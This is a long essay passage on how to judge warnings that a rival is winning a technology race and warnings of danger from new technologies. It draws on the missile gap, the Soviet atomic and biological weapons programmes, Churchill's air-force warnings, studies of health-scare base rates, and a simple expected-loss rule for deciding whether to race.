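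The analysts could follow test flights, so they knew a good deal about the missile, but they couldn't see into the factories and knew very little about how many the Soviets were making. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The CIA accepted this bluff as fact in a paper that June.

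There were signs that the estimates of the Soviet missile force were too high. A panel of American missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August there had been only 15, and the panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody had seen anything on that scale. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range.

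But the U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the CIA concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployed missiles did not mean there were none. This was true, but the lack of evidence was still some evidence that the force was small. Suppose an analyst thinks she would have a 30% chance of finding no launch site if the Soviets had 150 launchers, and a 95% chance if they had four. Finding none then roughly triples the odds that they had four rather than 150.

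The estimates for the middle of 1961 did come down, but slowly:

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | low end of the main range |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | about 50 | agreed with the main figure |
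| Later analysis | 4 launchers | – | – |

Looking back over the whole Soviet programme, the CIA later concluded that the Soviet Union had four missiles in 1961. Popular accounts, including *Are you really in a race?*, often attribute this number to that year's June intelligence estimate, but neither that estimate nor the one in September gave it. Even the September estimate was too high by at least a factor of two, though the error no longer mattered much by then, since the United States had about forty ICBMs of its own.

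Two new sources made it possible to correct the mistake, which had lasted nearly four years. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the gap was a hoax. The CIA notes that the figure of 140 to 200 launchers was largely unchanged when Americans elected John F. Kennedy, one of the senators who had supported the Air Force's view.

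The September estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), explains where the analysts had gone wrong. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable, but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. In about 1958 the Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts had judged Soviet capabilities correctly but had not anticipated this decision.

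Each military service also had a budget to defend. Parkinson and Potter say that the dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which would receive many of the new American weapons, argued that the Soviet force would be large, and the Army and Navy argued that it would be small. The lower figures proved more accurate, but the Army and Navy were competing for the same money, so an outsider could not have told which estimate was right by asking who had a motive. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* gives another example of this rivalry. In 1960 the Air Force's bomber command won control of the national plan for nuclear war. Its simulations then showed new weaknesses in the Navy's aircraft carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers.

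The Soviet threat was still real. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, and new evidence strongly supported that figure. It forecast 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Later in the decade, American intelligence erred in the other direction. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes a general tendency in the 1960s to underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, because analysts did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

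### The bomb that came early

The first Soviet atomic test had already shown how wrong an underestimate could be. In October 1946, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953, near the end of that range, as the most probable. The CIA repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets tested their bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts gave the 1953 date again after the test, three days before Truman announced it.

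The analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore. Steury describes the evidence they set aside. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant.

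The Bitterfeld calcium was enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts' figures for Soviet ore were too low to support such a large programme, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. They should have doubted the ore figures instead, because the Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence.

An estimate of July 1949 gave mid-1950 as the earliest feasible date for a Soviet atomic bomb, which was too late even though the estimate was deliberately cautious. A cover note held by the National Security Archive explains that military planners put "a premium on being safe", so the estimate assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. According to War on the Rocks, General Groves expected the Soviets to take twenty years, and Truman thought they would never build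 a bomb.

The Franck committee and most American atomic scientists were about right. But the committee used its forecast to argue for international control, so an accurate warning that a rival will soon catch up is not necessarily an argument for racing. Underestimating a rival can also make a race worse. The shock of losing the nuclear monopoly helped produce NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a massive increase in military spending.

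### A secret programme after a treaty

Western governments took far longer to discover the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which developed them while presenting itself as a civilian biotechnology organisation.

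In *Nuclear blindness*, Davis (1999) estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites at its height, and that the Soviet defence ministry employed another 15,000 in its own facilities. The Soviets could produce hundreds of tons of agent at each of at least nine sites. The agents included smallpox, plague and anthrax.

Meanwhile, Western governments had closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. Anthrax escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, yet that year a senior British official described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. Davis blames a habit of judging weapons by the size of the explosion. Western governments learned of their mistake mainly from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989, and British and American experts visited some of the sites in January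 1991. President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992, when it was nearly twenty years old.

Soviet leaders also misjudged their rival. According to Davis, they did not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons. American deception may have encouraged this belief. The FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that in the late 1960s the American government spread false hints of a secret programme, a deception that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake".

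Fear of the Americans was probably not the only reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, says Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists stressed its military value to win government support for genetic engineering. The official documents are still secret, so historians cannot say how much the leaders believed the warning and how much they found it convenient.

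### Churchill and the German air force

Winston Churchill's warnings in the 1930s are probably the most famous example of a call to race that people later judged to be right. In November 1934, when he was out of office, he told the House of Commons that Germany's air force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year. He said it would be almost 50% stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly twice as strong in 1937. Stanley Baldwin replied for the government that Britain would keep a clear lead.

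In March 1935 Hitler told visiting British ministers that Germany had already reached air parity with Britain, and in May Baldwin admitted to the Commons that he had been "completely wrong" about the future. But Hitler was exaggerating, much as Khrushchev did later, so Churchill was first vindicated partly by a false claim.

Germany did rearm very quickly. It had roughly twice as many front-line aircraft as Britain by September 1939, about two years later than Churchill had predicted. His prediction about the effects of bombing was less accurate. In the same speech he said that a week or ten days of intensive attacks on London could hardly kill or maim fewer than 30,000 or 40,000 people. During the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, German bombers killed about 43,000 civilians in the whole of Britain over roughly eight months, flying from bases in France and the Low Countries that Germany did not have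 in 1934.

Churchill was right that Germany was a serious danger and was rearming faster than the government admitted, though several of his figures were too high. Being right about the danger does not show that his policy would have done better. If Britain had bought many more aircraft in 1935, it would have filled its squadrons with biplanes that were out of date by 1940. The Hurricane and the Spitfire, the modern fighters that defended Britain that summer, entered service only in 1937 and 1938. But earlier orders might have given the factories and pilots valuable practice.

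### Are you sure that you are in a race?

Haydn Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022 for people who work on the risks of AI. He feared that they might one day support a crash programme because they believed a rival was about to win. His two main examples are Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who in the late 1950s joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force.

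Ellsberg had opposed nuclear weapons as a schoolboy. At RAND he read secret estimates of Soviet missiles and became convinced that only American strength could prevent a surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He didn't join the generous pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. When he saw the new figures in 1961, he realised he had spent years on what he later called "an illusory threat".

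Belfield draws three lessons. People should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. They should be wary of secrecy, which can protect a false belief from criticism and make those who share it feel special. And scientists should remember that governments need them to argue for a crash programme and to carry it out.

He also claims that the two scares did great harm. He thinks the fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, and the missile gap may have brought the ICBM build-up forward by about five years. He suggests that the prospects for international control might have been much better if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. These are guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and the one about ICBMs is doubtful. The Soviets really had tested an ICBM first, so the United States would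 have had a strong reason to build some even with perfect intelligence.

Christian Ruhl replied that the essay showed some hindsight bias. In 1939 it was possible that a murderous regime would get nuclear weapons first, and given that uncertainty, Ruhl thought the decision to build the bomb was right. Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", but he answered that better information in 1942 would still have been extremely useful.

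Stefan Schubert objected to Belfield's choice of examples. Belfield drew his lessons from two cases in which people overestimated a rival, and only briefly mentioned that Americans underestimated the Soviet atomic programme. Two selected cases cannot show which mistake is more common. Belfield accepted this too, and said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale rather than a general rule.

Schubert is right, and adding the other cases in this section does not solve the problem, because they are famous for somebody's large mistake. Roughly accurate intelligence rarely gets a name like "the missile gap". But Belfield's advice to check what a rival is doing does not depend on overestimates being more common than underestimates. Checking is even more useful if governments often err in both directions.

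His demand for high confidence is harder to defend. In 1940 it would have required evidence about German plans that nobody in America had. The analysts who underestimated the Soviet bomb also had a demanding standard, in a way, because they preferred hard geological data to an informant's reports from a factory. A government that waits for certainty will have fewer false alarms but miss more real programmes. Weighing one kind of error against the other requires a decision rule.

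### Was it rational to arm?

The political scientist Charles Glaser offers a way to judge a build-up without relying on its outcome. He calls arming *suboptimal* when "the state's decision to launch a buildup is poorly matched to its security environment". He compares the decision with what a rational state would have done given the same aims, resources and information about its rival. By this standard, a build-up can be justified even if the fear behind it later proves false, as long as the evidence supported that fear at the time. Arming against a rival that really is dangerous can still be suboptimal, for example if it frightens the rival and leaves both sides less safe.

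The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* distinguishes mistaken sprints from suboptimal ones. A sprint is mistaken if the rival is not racing, but it can still be the best choice on the information available. The article says that American scientists were "surely right" to support the atomic bomb project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, even though there was no German sprint.

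The missile gap is harder to judge. Just after Sputnik, it was reasonable to fear a large Soviet force and to speed up American missiles. By the spring of 1960, the Soviets had run fewer missile tests than expected, and the search for launch sites had found almost nothing. Officials who still insisted on the highest estimates had less excuse, because their own files contained the evidence against those estimates. But a surprise attack would have been so terrible that even a small chance of a large Soviet force justified some precautions. Dispersing bombers or keeping some in the air would have protected the country without threatening the Soviets as much as hundreds of new missiles did.

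### Leaving when the reason has gone

A government can pass Glaser's test when a race begins and fail it later, because its information changes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to prevent Germany from having the only bomb. In the autumn of 1944 a British colleague told him there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, whose account Belfield quotes, Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why.

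One reader of Belfield's essay points out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information as Rotblat. The reader concludes that people who have invested heavily in a race become less willing to leave it, even when the evidence that started it no longer holds. Rotblat's resignation does not show that everyone who stayed was irrational, since the war with Japan gave them a new reason to continue. But those who had joined only because of Germany should have asked whether they would have joined because of the war with Japan.

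Belfield thinks stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. The United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap disappeared. In the Soviet Union, the biological weapons programme created a large group of officials, officers and managers whose careers depended on it and who could lobby for its growth. Nixon had shown that a government could end such a programme, but the American one he ended was much smaller than Biopreparat became.

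Even after a warning of falling behind has been corrected, there can still be a good reason to act. Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax, but he also correctly warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. In late 1961 the American government could sensibly have cancelled the missiles it had ordered only because it thought it was behind, and kept enough to deal with the 75 to 125 Soviet launchers it then expected by 1963. To do this, it would have needed a record of which orders depended on which estimate.

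### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Belfield thought the most likely repeat would be an American project to build human-level AI, driven by fear of a Chinese one. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that progress in software is harder to verify than traditional weapons and, citing the AI expert Missy Cummings, relatively easy to fake. The article was sceptical of warnings in Washington about an "AI gap" with China, because the United States and its allies still dominated the semiconductor supply chain, high-impact research and AI talent. Those advantages describe each country's resources in 2022 more than the quality of its models. Scores on public tests measure quality more directly, but they cannot show what either country's laboratories have not released, or whether the Chinese government is attempting a sprint at all. American intelligence had the same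 difficulty with Soviet missiles, because it could follow the test flights but not see into the factories.

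## How often do early warnings of danger prove true?

To find out how often warnings of danger prove true, we need a *base rate*, the share of all comparable warnings that proved true. Calculating it requires counting the mistaken warnings too, most of which people have forgotten. We can't estimate it from famous warnings alone, because most of them became famous for turning out to be right, and others, such as the missile gap, for being mistaken.

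### The dissenters people remember

Suppose that over fifty years a thousand people publicly warn that a new technology will do serious harm, and fifty of them are right. Later writers describe twenty of the fifty correct warnings, because a predicted disaster makes a good story. They also mention ten of the 950 wrong ones, usually as a joke. Someone who reads only these thirty accounts would think that two in three warnings come true, when the actual rate is one in twenty.

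She might also learn the wrong lesson about character. If the twenty people who proved right were stubborn loners who annoyed their bosses, she may start to trust stubborn loners, even though the 940 people whose mistakes nobody wrote about may have been just as stubborn.

*Warnings*, a 2017 book by the former White House official Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is a well-known collection of stories about experts who were ignored. In a review, Bayesian Investor (2018) found Clarke and Eddy better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced they had explained how. The study of intelligence also relies on selected stories. Proctor (2025) writes in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* that case studies have been central to the field since Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor.

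Other collections select their cases more openly. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* contains alarms that its authors thought groundless, beginning with a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains only hazards, such as asbestos, on which governments acted too late. Someone who read only one of these books could easily conclude that nearly all warnings are false, or that nearly all are true, depending on the book. The ACSH collection lists the insecticide DDT as an unfounded scare, while the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) presents it as a danger that governments had enough evidence to tackle much earlier.

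### Thirty-one alarms

A fairer count needs a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew which were true. The nearest thing to one is in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), a study of public alarms about the health risks of technology. Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and had picked 45 to study in detail. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rules in choosing them.

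Mazur took 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971 and asked what scientists had concluded about them a generation later. The cases included thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the flavouring MSG, according to RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). A review of Mazur's book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) proved valid.

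Thirty-one cases are too few for a precise figure. Even if they were a random sample of such alarms, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Lawless also already knew how some of the cases had turned out. By 1977, for example, thalidomide was known to have caused birth defects. But he collected controversies whether or not the warnings behind them were true, so his list is much more useful than one limited to warnings that proved right or to false alarms.

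Mazur concluded that valid warnings usually looked different from mistaken ones from the start. They were more likely to come from a report of normal research at a recognised scientific institution, and less likely to come from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also less likely to appear when the news was already full of other health threats. One possible reason, suggested by Kuran and Sunstein's work on availability cascades, is that one scare makes people readier to believe the next.

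Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. Hype therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so heavy news coverage is not a reason to believe a warning or to dismiss it.

The source of a warning should have only a limited effect on whether a reader believes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that true warnings are twice as likely as false ones to come from a recognised institution. Mazur's odds of 18 to 13 would then become 36 to 13, or about 73%, for an institution's warnings. If true warnings were half as likely as false ones to come from an advocacy group, the odds for such a group's warnings would be 9 to 13, or about 41%, which is still far too high to ignore.

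Mazur may also have found patterns that arose by chance. What appears to be the abstract of Mazur's grant, on Grantome, describes a plan to decide first which warnings were valid and then search the cases for signs that set the valid ones apart. A researcher who tries ten irrelevant signs, each with a 5% chance of seeming to matter, has a 40% chance of being fooled by at least one. Mazur's signs are plausible, but they need to be tested on a new list of warnings before anyone relies on them heavily.

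Both signs would have wrongly marked Rachel Carson's warning as a false alarm, as Mazur points out. Her book *Silent Spring* (1962), about the harm from DDT and other pesticides, did more than almost any other warning to create the modern environmental movement. Carson had some scientific training, but she did not work at a research institution, and she wrote as a journalist and a citizen. Her warning also did not appear in isolation, because her readers remembered the cranberry scare, which Mazur counts as false, and the thalidomide disaster, which was real.

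Mazur's 58% applies only to warnings that became public controversies. The library magazine Choice noted in its review of Mazur that there is no comparable study of warnings that nobody hyped or heeded and that later proved true. The share among quiet warnings could be much higher or much lower, and in many cases nobody ever finds out whether the warning was true. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* followed up 56 newly reported suspicions of drug side effects. It found no study that confirmed any of them and one that contradicted a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, so on that evidence anywhere from none to 55 of the suspicions could be true.

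### Four in eighty-eight

When the European Environment Agency was preparing its first volume, its editors invited industry to send in examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature and interviewed experts for such examples. They found 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. Hansen and Tickner give a verdict on each case in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume.

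They call a case a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They define "high confidence" as 67% or more.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | mobile phones |
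| Regulators took no action | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | saccharin |

The four false positives were saccharin, food irradiation, a swine flu epidemic expected in 1976, and a maize disease that American officials thought would ruin a second harvest in 1971. Even these mistakes were mostly reasonable given what was known at the time. Researchers had found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later came to think that saccharin does not affect people the same way, but nobody could have known this when the government ordered the label.

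Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. But the 88 cases are a sample of accusations that a warning was false, so the 4 that proved to be false alarms don't show that only about 5% of all warnings are false. A warning that everyone accepts, such as the one about thalidomide, would never get on the list. Of the 88 cases, 28 cite the same book, the ACSH collection of unfounded scares, and only seven cite Mazur. The figure of 4 in 88 comes closer to measuring how often critics of regulation could prove their case by a strict standard.

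This strict standard can lower the count of false positives. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, because large studies found no link, but it does not count as a false positive here because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The high-confidence rule excludes another 32 cases for now. If later research cleared all of them, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

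The share of false alarms among all the risks that governments regulate could be higher than 5%, because the definition leaves out many candidates, or lower, because the list leaves out every undisputed hazard.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected more fundamentally that the original study had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". He complained that it treated doubtful statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the search found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that their verdicts are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They published the whole list so that others could try, and they remain confident that genuine false positives are rare in the literature.

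Of the seven alleged false alarms they took from Mazur, they classify two, mercury in fish and MSG, as real risks. If Mazur counted both as false alarms and they are right, his total of true warnings would rise from 18 of 31 to 20 of 31, or 65%.

### The same cases, the opposite conclusion

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined many of the same alarms with his students and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *But is it true?* (Wildavsky 1995) has chapters on 14 of the topics on Hansen and Tickner's list. Hansen and Tickner classify 11 of these as real risks, including DDT, dioxin, acid rain and global warming, and only saccharin as a false positive. But the New York Times Book Review summed up Wildavsky's conclusion by saying that, apart from the loss of the ozone layer, claims of imminent catastrophe are "mostly false, unproven, or negligible".

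Acid rain shows how both sides can disagree about the same evidence. Wildavsky thought it posed little or no threat to America's forests. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner rightly call this a real risk, but anyone who had warned that acid rain was about to destroy the country's forests was wrong. Wildavsky was asking whether a catastrophe was coming, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was any real risk, which will be true much more often.

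They also treat doubtful cases differently. Wildavsky counts an unproven danger against the people who warned of it, while Hansen and Tickner call it a false alarm only if there is good evidence of safety. If a third of all cases are undecided, this choice alone can change the result from mostly false warnings to mostly true or possible ones.

Wildavsky's last chapter rejects the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, while Hansen and Tickner defend the principle. Their policy positions are a reason to check their classifications, but do not make either of them wrong. Hansen and Tickner also had nearly twenty more years of research on global warming to use.

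A useful base rate therefore has to specify the claim. "Pesticides harm some wildlife" and "pesticides will cause an epidemic of cancer" are different warnings, even if the same campaigner makes both in one speech. A list that counts a warning as correct because mountain spruce were damaged is little help in estimating how often warnings of catastrophe come true.

### Warnings that people heed

A warning that persuades people to remove a danger can later look just like a false alarm. Wildavsky's exception, the ozone layer, is an example. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs. They later phased them out almost completely, and the worst damage never happened.

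Suppose a reader thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false. She believes that, if it is true, the chance of disaster is 90% if nobody acts and 5% if everybody does. If it is false, there will be no disaster either way.

- If nobody acts and nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.10 to 1, and her probability that the warning was true should fall from 50% to about 9%.
- If everybody acts and nothing happens, the ratio is 0.95 to 1, and her probability should fall only to about 49%.

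People who mock a warning because the disaster never happened often ignore what was done to prevent it. But campaigners can abuse the same argument by claiming credit for every disaster that didn't happen. To tell a successful warning from a false one, we need evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

For ozone, some of that evidence came before the treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In its first volume, published in 2001, the European Environment Agency expected the damage already done to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years. Atmospheric scientists have also used computer models to simulate a world in which CFC production kept growing, and most of the ozone layer there is gone by the 2060s. These results depend on the models' assumptions, but researchers can test ozone models against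 measurements of the real atmosphere.

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had often stored only the last two digits of a year, so in January 2000 a computer might read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Many people decided that the problem had been a hoax, but many of the engineers replied that their work had prevented failures.

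Engineers can help to settle this by testing systems that were never repaired. For example, they can set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a payroll program and see whether it fails. Such tests showed that the fault was real, but not how much trouble thousands of these faults would have caused together.

Several countries that made little effort got through the new year about as smoothly as countries that had spent heavily, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Suppose our reader thinks a true warning would have meant a 60% chance of serious trouble in an unprepared country. Seeing one such country avoid serious trouble lowers her probability that the warning was true from 50% to about 29%. Seeing five avoid it would lower her probability to about 1% if the countries were independent. But they were not, because they ran many of the same programs, and a manufacturer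 that repaired a program for its American customers usually supplied the repair everywhere. Some also depended less on computers.

The swine flu scare of 1976 allows a much clearer comparison. That January, a new strain made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The programme ran into delays, then stopped in December after reports that some people had developed a rare nerve disease following their injections. By then it had vaccinated only 40 million of about 200 million Americans.

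No epidemic followed, but the vaccine cannot be the reason, because four fifths of Americans had not received it and swine flu did not reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. There had been an earlier sign of this when British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms. The warning was false, but Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight Ford's decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists then knew and how many people might have died.

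The evidence on nitrites is less clear. These chemicals prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, in cured meat, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can also form compounds that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds. The ACSH collection lists nitrites as an unfounded scare. But if bacon has caused few cancers since 1978, this may be because producers changed the recipe.

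### From health hazards to races

Some warnings about a technology race closely resemble those that Mazur studied. One of his 31 cases concerned nuclear weapons tests, which scattered radioactive fallout. Researchers could measure the fallout and estimate its effect on health, much as they would for a pesticide. They could do the same for a leak from a biological weapons plant or an explosion in a warhead store. For physical dangers like these, a base rate of around one half is a sensible starting point, and at that rate a government has no excuse to assume that an alarm is false.

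His figure is much less useful for judging the Franck committee's forecast that a nuclear arms race would probably lead to war, because a rival government can change its plans after hearing a warning or seeing the response to it. Warning people about saccharin doesn't change its effect on the bladder.

If governments often react to warnings in ways that change the outcome, a simple count of successful predictions will overstate the value of warnings of falling behind and understate the value of warnings of danger. Suppose one country speeds up its missile programme because of a false report that its rival is ahead. The rival notices and speeds up too. Two years later there really is a race, and the people who gave the false warning appear to have been right. Suppose instead that both governments listen to a warning of danger and sign a treaty. The disaster does not happen, so the people who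 warned of it appear to have been wrong.

It is also harder to find out what would have happened otherwise. There is seldom a comparison group like the unvaccinated countries of 1976, because a war between the main rivals would affect nearly everybody. York's alternative history of the hydrogen bomb is the closest equivalent to the ozone models, but chemists understand how chlorine destroys ozone far better than anyone understands what Stalin would have done.

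There have also been very few technology races. If a historian found six comparable warnings about them and judged three to be true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 12% to 88%, even if the six were independent. They probably would not be, since most would come from the same rivalry between two countries. The result would also depend heavily on which cases she chose. The Franck Report could be grouped with scientists' warnings about new technologies, more than half of which proved true in Mazur's sample, or with forecasts of nuclear war, such as Snow's and Russell's, none of which has come true so far.

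Secrecy makes it hard to list early warnings. Lawless's team worked from the popular news and left out problems of government security, apart from one case of sheep dying near an army testing ground at Dugway, Utah. Szilard's petition would not have qualified in 1945 because it was still secret. Historians know about it largely because Szilard became famous, and there may be dozens of similar letters from people who did not.

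Warnings of falling behind are easier to count in one respect, because intelligence agencies regularly estimate a rival's forces and keep the estimates on file, whether or not the results are interesting. A historian could compare every declassified American estimate of Soviet missiles with the number the Soviet Union really had. These would include the estimate of September 1961, whose forecast for mid-1963 was accurate but brought no one fame.

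## How should a warning be weighed before the outcome is known?

A government can use a base rate to make a first guess at whether a warning is true, but a warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Most houses never catch fire, but a smoke alarm is a sensible purchase. The decision depends on the probability of the harm, its size, and what the government would have to give up to prevent it.

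### The cost of a false alarm

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for precautions. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the harm has a probability of *p*, then doing nothing costs *pL* on average and acting costs *C*. So it is better to act when

> p > C / L

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply this rule to Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy cries "wolf" until the villagers stop coming and a wolf destroys the flock. They suppose that each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, or $60, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The villagers should therefore turn out whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

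Such a low threshold must produce many false alarms, even if the boy's estimates are perfect. When the chance of a wolf is just above 10%, about nine calls in ten will be false. Ten alarms cost the village $600 in lost work. If the chance is 20% each time, on average eight of the ten are false, but the other two save $1,200 worth of sheep. So a false alarm does not show that the villagers were wrong to come.

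The blog worldspiritsockpuppet gives a more extreme case, in which losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, so up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. The blog concedes that someone who only ever warns of small probabilities can then excuse any number of failures. But the excuse weakens with repetition. If the boy gives a 10% chance of a wolf on thirty separate nights and none ever comes, either he has overestimated the danger or something has happened that had only a 4% chance.

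In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf after the first alarm and decide that the boy's probabilities are wrong. The next time he calls, some stay in bed and feel smug when no wolf appears. By Roulston and Smith's figures, they were right to stay in bed because 5% is below the threshold for responding, and they would have been right even if the wolf had come.

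The right threshold also varies from person to person. A villager who owns half the flock should get up for a smaller chance of a wolf than one who owns a single lamb. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who announces only "wolf" or "no wolf" has assumed how burdensome it is for everyone to respond and how much they could lose if they don't, while one who gives a probability lets each listener decide. A general who tells a minister only that the rival is ahead has similarly made part of the minister's decision for him.

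### A rule for racing

The village's precaution costs a little time and does no other harm. Racing is different, because it may prevent one disaster and cause another. The rule therefore needs more terms:

- *q* is the probability that the rival is really racing.
- *s* is the amount by which racing would cut a racing rival's chance of winning alone.
- *V* is the loss if the rival does win alone.
- *a* is the added chance of catastrophe that racing brings.
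- *D* is the loss from that catastrophe.
- *C* is the cost of racing.

Racing is better than holding back when

> q × s × V > a × D + C

The left side is the expected loss that racing prevents, and the right side is the expected loss it causes plus its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* is 0.4, *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and *C* is 5.

| Probability that the rival is racing (*q*) | Added chance of catastrophe (*a*) | Loss prevented | Loss caused, plus cost | Better choice |
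|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 | 15 | race |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4 | 15 | stop, or do not start |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 | 55 | hold back |

A warning of falling behind is an argument for raising *q*, and a warning of danger is an argument for raising *a*. When *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a government that was right to start racing should stop, just as Rotblat stopped working on the bomb in 1944 when he heard that Germany had no bomb programme.

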